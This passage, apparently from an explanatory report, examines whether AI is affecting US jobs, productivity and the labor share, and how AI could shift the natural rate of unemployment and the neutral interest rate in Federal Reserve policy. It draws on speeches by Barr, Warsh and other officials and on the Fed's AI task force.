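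Few dispute that these young workers are doing badly, but it is harder to tell whether AI is the reason. The original study accounted for shocks to individual firms, so its result does not simply come from struggling companies that employ many young programmers. But this does not rule out a shock to programming jobs across all firms. For example, interest rates rose steeply in 2022, after technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic.

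The payroll data and the New York Fed's finding on junior and senior job advertisements can both be right, although they seem to contradict each other. Most workers aged 22 to 25 were hired recently, while most older workers have been in their jobs for longer, so an equal cut in junior and senior hiring reduces the number of young workers much faster. A general hiring slowdown can therefore create a gap between age groups even if AI isn't doing beginners' work in particular.

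If a single drop in hiring around 2022 or 2023 caused the gap, it would keep widening for a few years as people who started work before the drop turn 26 and leave the group. The gap should then level off by about 2027, when nearly everyone in the group will have started after the drop. If it keeps widening after that, a one-time slowdown will no longer explain it, and AI will look much more likely.

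Researchers can also look for the cause by following the firms that adopt AI. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) does this with the résumés of 65 million workers at more than 280,000 firms, using the text of job advertisements to identify firms that are adopting generative AI. Barr said the paper reaches a similar conclusion to the payroll study. The evidence that AI has made it harder to start a career in some occupations is suggestive, and better than it was in 2025, but how much of the added difficulty is due to AI is still unknown.

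This matters even if the numbers are small. Barr noted that people who enter a weak labor market can earn less for years afterwards.

### The economy as a whole

A transformative change should eventually show up in national statistics, and so far it has not. The unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, 2026). Payrolls fell while unemployment was low, a situation similar to one Barr had described in February. Employers were hiring few people and dismissing few, and because the labor force was hardly growing, unemployment could stay steady with almost no new jobs. He called this balance "delicate". Low hiring is also hard on young people whatever AI does, since they are the ones looking for a first job.

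Productivity growth is solid but not exceptional. Nonfarm business productivity rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter, at the low end of its range over the past two years (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent…*). In February 2026, Barr used growth in the late 1990s, which was closer to 3 percent a year, as the benchmark for his incremental scenario. He also warned against crediting AI with recent gains. Productivity had been growing well for five years, and he attributed this to the pandemic, when a worker shortage led firms to invest in labor-saving technology and many people started businesses.

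The labor share looks more alarming. Barr said in a speech at Yale University on 12 November 2026 that it had fallen to a record low of 52.8 percent in the second quarter. According to Reuters, it had stayed between 60 and 65 percent from the Second World War until early this century. International Business Times (2026) reports in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy…* that employee pay and benefits made up an even lower share, 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, in the third quarter.

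The two figures are different measures, so the gap between them does not mean that workers' share fell three points in a single summer. The 49.6 percent covers the whole economy, including government, but leaves out what self-employed people earn from their own work. The 52.8 percent appears to be the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figure for nonfarm businesses, which includes an estimate of those earnings but leaves out government. Both figures are low compared with their own past levels.

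The labor share falls whenever hourly pay grows more slowly than output per hour, whatever the reason, so a fall alone doesn't show that AI is the cause. The decline began some twenty years before ChatGPT, and economists have attributed it to weaker unions, offshoring and the growing power of large companies, among other things. IANS reports that Barr thinks measurement problems explain part of the fall, although the downward trend remains after adjustments.

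AI could also reduce the labor share without replacing any workers. If chipmakers and AI companies earn enormous profits, a larger share of national income goes to their owners, even if every worker keeps the same job at the same pay. A labor share that fell fastest in the industries that use AI most, and only after they adopted it, would be better evidence of replacement.

### What did Barr conclude?

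In February 2026, Barr thought the evidence best fitted gradual adoption. In July he still saw little sign of displacement across the economy, citing Liu and Webber among others, but acknowledged some evidence that AI had made it harder for young people to enter certain jobs. On 29 September he gave a speech in Detroit, and Campbell (2026), in *Barr: 'now is the time' to prepare for AI-driven job losses*, reported his view that AI had not yet had a material impact on the labor market.

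At Yale, Barr said there had been "relatively little displacement of workers by AI", and that AI was increasing demand in some sectors and creating occupations. He also saw signs that it was replacing workers in some sectors, especially younger and less experienced ones. He expected AI to take over tasks with predictable outcomes and clear boundaries first, and to be more likely to assist people whose work depends on judgment, relationships or creativity. This is close to the pattern in METR's tests.

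Barr urged society to start preparing for serious disruption in the short term. He had made the same appeal in February, in almost the same words, so it was not a response to worse data. He wanted preparation to begin while AI adoption was still relatively early, so that society could realize the long-term benefits.

Calm employment figures are weaker evidence for the incremental scenario than they seem, because the early years of a transformation could look much like the present. Since the Reykjavík speech, AI's abilities have grown many times faster than its use, and employment has hardly moved. Tests of those abilities may exaggerate how useful AI is at work, or firms may need time to reorganize, as they did with electricity. Employment may also hold up while AI learns to do most of a job, because people are still needed for the rest, and then drop quickly once AI can do that too. Wages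 follow a similar path in Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario.

Barr set no level of business AI use, decline in job openings or loss of employment that would mark the transformative scenario, so for a while almost any figures could be called consistent with gradual adoption. The data so far suggest some possible signs of transformation. The shortfall among young workers could spread to experienced ones, who have been safe up to now. Firms that adopt AI could start advertising fewer jobs overall, a decline Liu and Webber did not find, or many more businesses could tell the Census Bureau that AI had reduced their employment. Productivity growth well above that of the late 1990s, combined with falling employment, would be even stronger evidence.

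None of Barr's four signs would give much warning of the stalled scenario if it began with investors withdrawing their money, because AI might keep improving and more businesses might keep adopting it until the funding stopped. The debts of the companies building data centers are a better warning sign for that case.

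## What would AI change for interest-rate decisions?

In Reykjavík, Barr singled out two quantities that the Federal Reserve relies on to set interest rates and that AI could change. The natural rate of unemployment (u*) is the unemployment rate when employment is as high as the economy can sustain without undesirably high inflation. When unemployment is above u*, the Fed has some room to cut rates. The neutral interest rate (r*) is the inflation-adjusted rate consistent with an economy at its potential and inflation at 2 percent. An inflation-adjusted rate above r* slows the economy, and one below r* stimulates it.

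Economists have to estimate both quantities because neither can be observed, as both are defined by conditions that rarely hold. For r*, these are full employment, 2 percent inflation, growth at potential and no shocks, a combination that the Philadelphia Fed (2026) calls an "unlikely alignment". Barr cited three methods for estimating u*. One averages the typical unemployment rates of different demographic groups. Another infers u* from inflation. If inflation keeps rising while unemployment is 4 percent, for example, u* is probably higher than 4 percent. The third measures how readily job seekers and employers with vacancies find each other. For r*, he suggested watching how economic activity responds to interest rates and using financial market prices to estimate long-run rates. All of these methods except the one using market prices rely on past data, so they would be late to detect an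 effect of AI.

### How AI could change the natural rate of unemployment

Barr described one way AI could raise u* and another way it could lower it. u* could rise if the jobs on offer no longer match the skills of people looking for work, who then need more time to retrain and switch careers. When flows into and out of unemployment balance, *u\* = s/(s + f)*, where *s* is the share of employed people who lose their jobs each month and *f* is the share of unemployed people who find one. If *s* is 1.5 percent and *f* is 35 percent, u* is about 4.1 percent. If mismatch cuts *f* to 28 percent and *s* stays the same, u* rises to about 5.1 percent. The average job search lengthens by about three weeks, from roughly 2.9 months to 3.6.

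The formula gives u* only if job finding has slowed because of mismatch. If *f* falls to 28 percent because customers are spending less and employers are hiring less, actual unemployment also rises to 5.1 percent, but u* stays at 4.1 percent.

AI could lower u* by changing who is in the labor force. Barr's example was a shift towards groups such as college graduates, who are more likely to be in the labor force and less likely to be unemployed. If unemployment is typically 2.5 percent for graduates and 5 percent for everyone else, raising graduates' share of the workforce from 40 to 50 percent would lower the average from 4 percent to 3.75. That effect is small, and such a shift would normally take decades, so mismatch looks like the larger risk over the next few years.

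The calculation also assumes that graduates keep their low unemployment rate, which is doubtful if AI is best at the work graduates do. A lower u* doesn't necessarily mean that workers are better off, either. If displaced drivers give up looking for work, graduates make up a larger share of the remaining workforce, which lowers u* without helping the drivers.

### How AI could change the neutral interest rate

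Barr said that permanently faster productivity growth tends to raise r*. The usual explanation starts from a relation between growth, saving and interest rates:

$$r^* = \rho + \theta g$$

Here *g* is the long-run growth rate of income per person, *ρ* is how much people prefer spending now to spending later, and *θ* is how strongly they want to keep their spending even over time. People who expect to be much richer in ten years want to spend some of that money now, so they save less or borrow. Businesses also want to borrow more, because investment pays better in a fast-growing economy. Interest rates then have to rise until saving and borrowing balance. If *θ* is 1 and growth rises from 1.5 to 2 percent a year, r* rises by half a percentage point. If *θ* is 2, it rises by a full point.

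Estimates of AI's effect on productivity therefore imply very different interest rates. If *θ* is 1 and faster productivity growth raises income growth by the same amount, the gains estimated by Filippucci and colleagues would raise r* by 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points, while those estimated by Acemoglu would make no noticeable difference.

A one-time productivity gain does not have this lasting effect. Suppose AI makes the economy 5 percent more productive in a single year and growth then returns to 1.5 percent. People are richer but have no reason to expect their incomes to grow faster from then on, so expected growth and the neutral rate return to where they started. Musalem notes that if people expect part of the gain to fade, expected growth drops below normal and the neutral rate falls for a while.

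Barr thought either of his scenarios might lead to permanently faster growth. This seems optimistic for the incremental one, because cheaper work raises output only once unless AI also speeds up research. The difference between a one-time gain and permanently faster growth may matter little to the Fed in practice, since adoption that takes fifteen years could keep r* higher for most of that time.

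AI could also lower r*. Musalem describes a chain in which AI displaces workers, the labor share falls, inequality rises and r* comes under downward pressure. Inequality affects r* through saving, because rich households save more of their income. If 5 percent of national income moves from households that save 5 percent of it to households that save 40 percent, total saving rises by 1.75 percent of national income. The extra saving increases the supply of funds to lend, which pushes interest rates down.

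In New York in February 2026, Barr argued that households might instead save less because they expected their wages to grow. That is plausible if AI spreads gradually and pay rises with productivity. It is less plausible in his jobless boom, where many people would expect to lose their earnings and would have good reason to save beforehand. Investment in such a boom would be enormous, so r* might still rise, but the direction is much less certain than in the incremental scenario.

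### What do officials estimate?

The Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates. Every quarter, its members project where unemployment and the policy rate will settle in the longer run, after current shocks have passed. These projections are the closest thing to official estimates of u* and r*.

The median FOMC projection for longer-run unemployment was 4.2 percent in every round from March 2025 to March 2026 (St. Louis Fed, *Longer Run FOMC Summary of Economic Projections for the Civilian Unemployment Rate*, 2026) and was still 4.2 percent in June (Yardeni Research, *FOMC SEP Monitor*). The median for the longer-run policy rate rose from 3.0 to about 3.1 percent in March 2026 (Newsquawk, *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections*) and did not change in June. Subtracting 2 percent inflation gives an r* of about 1.1 percent. The Federal Reserve (2026) released another round of projections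 on 16 September, so the medians may have changed since June.

From before the Reykjavík speech to June, the typical official left u* unchanged and revised r* by about a tenth of a point. Barr said in February that he had raised his own estimate of r* "modestly" in 2025 because of higher productivity. He attributed most of that productivity growth to the aftermath of the pandemic, so his revision is weak evidence about AI's effect. The June median excludes Kevin Warsh, who became chairman in 2026. According to the FRED Blog's *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections, June 2026* (2026), he was the only one of the 19 participants who did not submit projections.

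### How much does a wrong estimate matter?

A simple policy rule shows what is at stake. This is one version of the Taylor rule, named after the economist John Taylor:

$$i = r^* + \pi + 0.5(\pi - 2) - (u - u^*)$$

The policy rate is *i*, inflation is *π* and unemployment is *u*, all in percent. The rule gives a higher rate when inflation is above 2 percent and a lower one when unemployment is above u*. For example, an economy might have 3 percent inflation and 5.1 percent unemployment.

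| Estimate of u* | Estimate of r* | Policy rate from the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 percent | 1.0 percent | 3.5 percent |
| 4.1 percent | 1.5 percent | 4.0 percent |
| 5.1 percent | 1.0 percent | 4.5 percent |
| 5.1 percent | 1.5 percent | 5.0 percent |

If AI has raised both quantities and officials have noticed neither change, they set the rate at 3.5 percent when it should be 5. That is six of the Fed's usual quarter-point steps too low, and it would feed inflation. Officials could just as easily set the rate too high. If they mistook a recession for an effect of AI, they would choose 4.5 percent when the rule calls for 3.5, and people who could have had jobs would stay out of work.

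The Fed does not follow any such rule mechanically. In his August speech at the central bankers' annual gathering in Jackson Hole, *In Our Time* (2026), Warsh said he wished something like a Taylor rule could be relied upon, "but our knowledge just doesn't extend that far". One alternative is to respond to changes in unemployment and inflation, which requires no estimate of u* or r*. Under that approach, however, a rate that starts at the wrong level can stay there for a long time.

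### Why is a recession hard to tell from automation?

Barr said in February that monetary policy can address a cyclical downturn but "cannot address the structural factors that determine the long-run rates of employment". If a company lays off a hundred customer-support agents because sales fell, lower interest rates can revive spending, and the company rehires as sales recover. If it lays them off because a chatbot now answers the phones, the chatbot will also handle the extra calls when sales rise. Lower rates may create jobs elsewhere, but the agents may not have the skills for them, and the extra spending pushes up prices in the meantime. Retraining and help with finding work, which the Fed doesn't provide, are more useful to those agents.

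Unemployment rises and people take longer to find work both in a recession and when workers don't match the available jobs. Vacancies normally help to distinguish the two, because employers advertise fewer jobs in a recession, whereas a mismatch leaves jobs unfilled while people search. AI could make this test unreliable, because if it replaces workers without creating vacancies, the figures would resemble those of an ordinary recession. Inflation is the other usual clue, since weak demand tends to lower it, but heavy investment in data centers could keep inflation up even while other parts of the economy were weak.

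The two causes can also occur together. A firm that has put off reorganizing around AI may do it when a recession forces it to cut staff. Displaced workers also spend less, which leads to further job losses. The Fed has one policy rate for the whole labor market, and Barr added that some parts of that market may face structural change while others do not.

Productivity trends are hard to recognize in real time, which John Williams, president of the New York Fed, calls "the recognition problem". US productivity growth has averaged about 3 percent a year in good eras and 1.5 percent in poor ones, but annual growth has ranged from minus 2 to 7 percent. Williams (2026), in *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking*, shows how slowly forecasters recognized past changes in the trend. Productivity growth slowed in the early 1970s, but the White House's Council of Economic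 Advisers lowered its estimate of the trend only gradually until 1979, when it made a sharp cut. Musalem blames the inflation of that decade partly on Fed officials who overestimated how fast the economy could grow.

He also reports that St. Louis Fed staff estimated a 25 percent probability that the US economy was in a high-growth period in the first quarter of 2026.

### Does the AI boom justify lower rates?

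In February, Barr said the AI boom was "unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates". He accepted that a lasting rise in productivity growth would let wages and output grow faster without adding to inflation. But he expected strong investment and lower saving to raise the neutral interest rate (r*), and he warned that the investment could raise inflation in the short term, for instance if data centers needed more electricity than the grid could deliver.

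His short-term warning has held up well. By November, several Fed officials were concerned that data centers were driving up demand for chips, electronic components, electricity and copper, according to Rugaber's (2026) Associated Press report, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*. Smartphone prices had just risen at the fastest pace on record. But AI only partly explains high inflation. In the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for September, staff also blamed earlier tariff increases and the effect of geopolitical events on energy and other costs.

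Warsh has been more optimistic. Before the autumn, he presented AI as a technology that could let the economy grow faster without worsening inflation. In that case, Rugaber writes, the Fed could lower rates. At Jackson Hole, Warsh said that "the potential for substantially higher growth is on the rise". In San Francisco on 16 November, he said that AI "could supercharge idea generation" and that growth could stay "substantially higher than the long-run average". He did not mention inflation in that speech, and he has not recently argued for rate cuts. However, the economist Ethan Harris, in *My Warsh decoder ring*, thinks he is "not ready to abandon the logic" for them.

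Part of the disagreement is about timing. Data centers add to demand as soon as companies start building them, while the extra supply comes later, once businesses have learned to use AI well. Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, said on 19 November that the buildout was currently raising demand and inflation and that productivity gains could reduce price pressures only "in the future", but he gave no date (Schneider, 2026, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*).

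Musalem opposes cutting rates in anticipation of productivity gains from AI. If the Fed resists inflation now, it can still lower rates later if the gains arrive, but if it cuts first and they never arrive, inflation stays high. He is also unconvinced by the argument that cheap borrowing would speed up investment in AI and so bring inflation down later. That argument assumes that the technology will raise productivity and that the Fed's rate has much influence on investment in it. And if investors started to doubt that inflation would return to 2 percent, they would demand higher long-term rates, which would make borrowing more expensive.

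The late 1990s are the best precedent for Warsh's optimism, because productivity accelerated and inflation fell. But the episode is a better argument for waiting to raise rates than for cutting them. Alan Greenspan's Fed recognized the acceleration and did not raise rates even as the economy seemed to be growing faster than it could sustain. Musalem points out that it did not cut rates because of the acceleration either. It kept the policy rate above 5 percent while underlying inflation fell from about 3 percent towards 2, so the inflation-adjusted rate stayed above 3 percent. It cut rates in 1998 in response to a financial crisis, and started raising them again within a year.

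Expectations are also different now. In Williams's simulations, faster productivity growth holds inflation down for a sustained period if people are slow to notice it. If they notice at once, inflation falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point. In the AI boom, investors are spending in anticipation of productivity gains that have yet to appear in the national figures, which is nearly the opposite of failing to notice gains that have already happened. Williams declined to speculate about AI.

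The dispute over r* is about where interest rates will settle once the boom is over. Warsh's optimism is an argument against lower rates then, because if AI keeps growth well above its long-run average, the standard relation implies a higher r*. Three days before the San Francisco speech, Jefferson said that permanently faster productivity growth may increase "firms' desire to invest and, hence, their demand for funding", and so raise interest rates.

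AI could eventually allow the Fed to cut rates and still leave them higher than they used to be. In the illustrative rule, with unemployment at u*, inflation of 3.5 percent and an r* of 1 percent give a policy rate of 5.25 percent. If AI later brings inflation down to 2 percent and raises r* to 1.5 percent, the policy rate falls by 1.75 percentage points to 3.5 percent. Without AI, r* would have stayed at 1 percent, and the rate would have settled at 3 percent once inflation returned to 2 percent.

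None of this has divided the Fed over its immediate decisions. On 16 September it voted 12 to 0 to raise the policy rate by a quarter point, to a range of 3.75 to 4 percent (Federal Reserve, 2026), so Barr and Warsh both supported the increase. In the *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026), Warsh called productivity growth "strong" and said inflation was too high. Inflation was then about 3.6 percent, which put the inflation-adjusted rate at roughly 0.3 percent. That was below the June estimate of r*, about 1.1 percent, so by that estimate monetary policy was still stimulating the economy. Schneider reported in November that the Fed was expected to raise rates again at its meeting on 8 and 9 December.

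### The Fed's task force on AI

On 17 June, after his first meeting as chairman, Warsh announced five task forces, one of them on productivity and jobs, according to the Washington Examiner's *Warsh announces five task forces to overhaul Fed* (2026). That group is to assess how AI and other general-purpose technologies affect the economy and what they imply for the Fed's employment and inflation goals. The Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026) page lists three leaders: the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the Microsoft executive Asha Sharma, and Charles I. Jones, a Stanford economist on leave at Anthropic.

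Harris complains that Warsh has staffed the task force with "true believers" who already agree that AI will let the economy grow faster without inflation and make room for rate cuts, so he sees no need for them to meet. All three leaders have ties to companies that invest in AI or sell it, which is a good reason to read their conclusions carefully. But Jones also studies economic growth professionally, and the task force's recommendations will be easier to judge than its members' presumed views.

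The task force held its public forum at the San Francisco Fed on 16 November. According to Duprey (2026) in *Kevin Warsh Wants to Know If AI Can Transform the Economy*, Warsh was scheduled to lead panels with Andreessen, the Stanford economist Nick Bloom and Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. Warsh called the forum's aim "a humble one", to ask the right questions. He also said that Fed staff had begun using models to generate "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts", a method much like Barr's. Pringle (2026), in *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*, describes the possibilities he raised. In the best case, workers and owners of capital share the gains, growth stays above its long-run average and the economy remains close to full employment. Alternatively, automation could raise unemployment, or AI could "disappoint" investors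 and cause a slowdown. These resemble Barr's three scenarios of February, but Warsh also warned that people could use AI to attack critical infrastructure.

Warsh expected most or all of the task forces to finish by the end of 2026, according to *Weekly Update* (fedagenda, 2026). He said at Jackson Hole that their recommendations would have "no bearing" on the Fed's current decisions.
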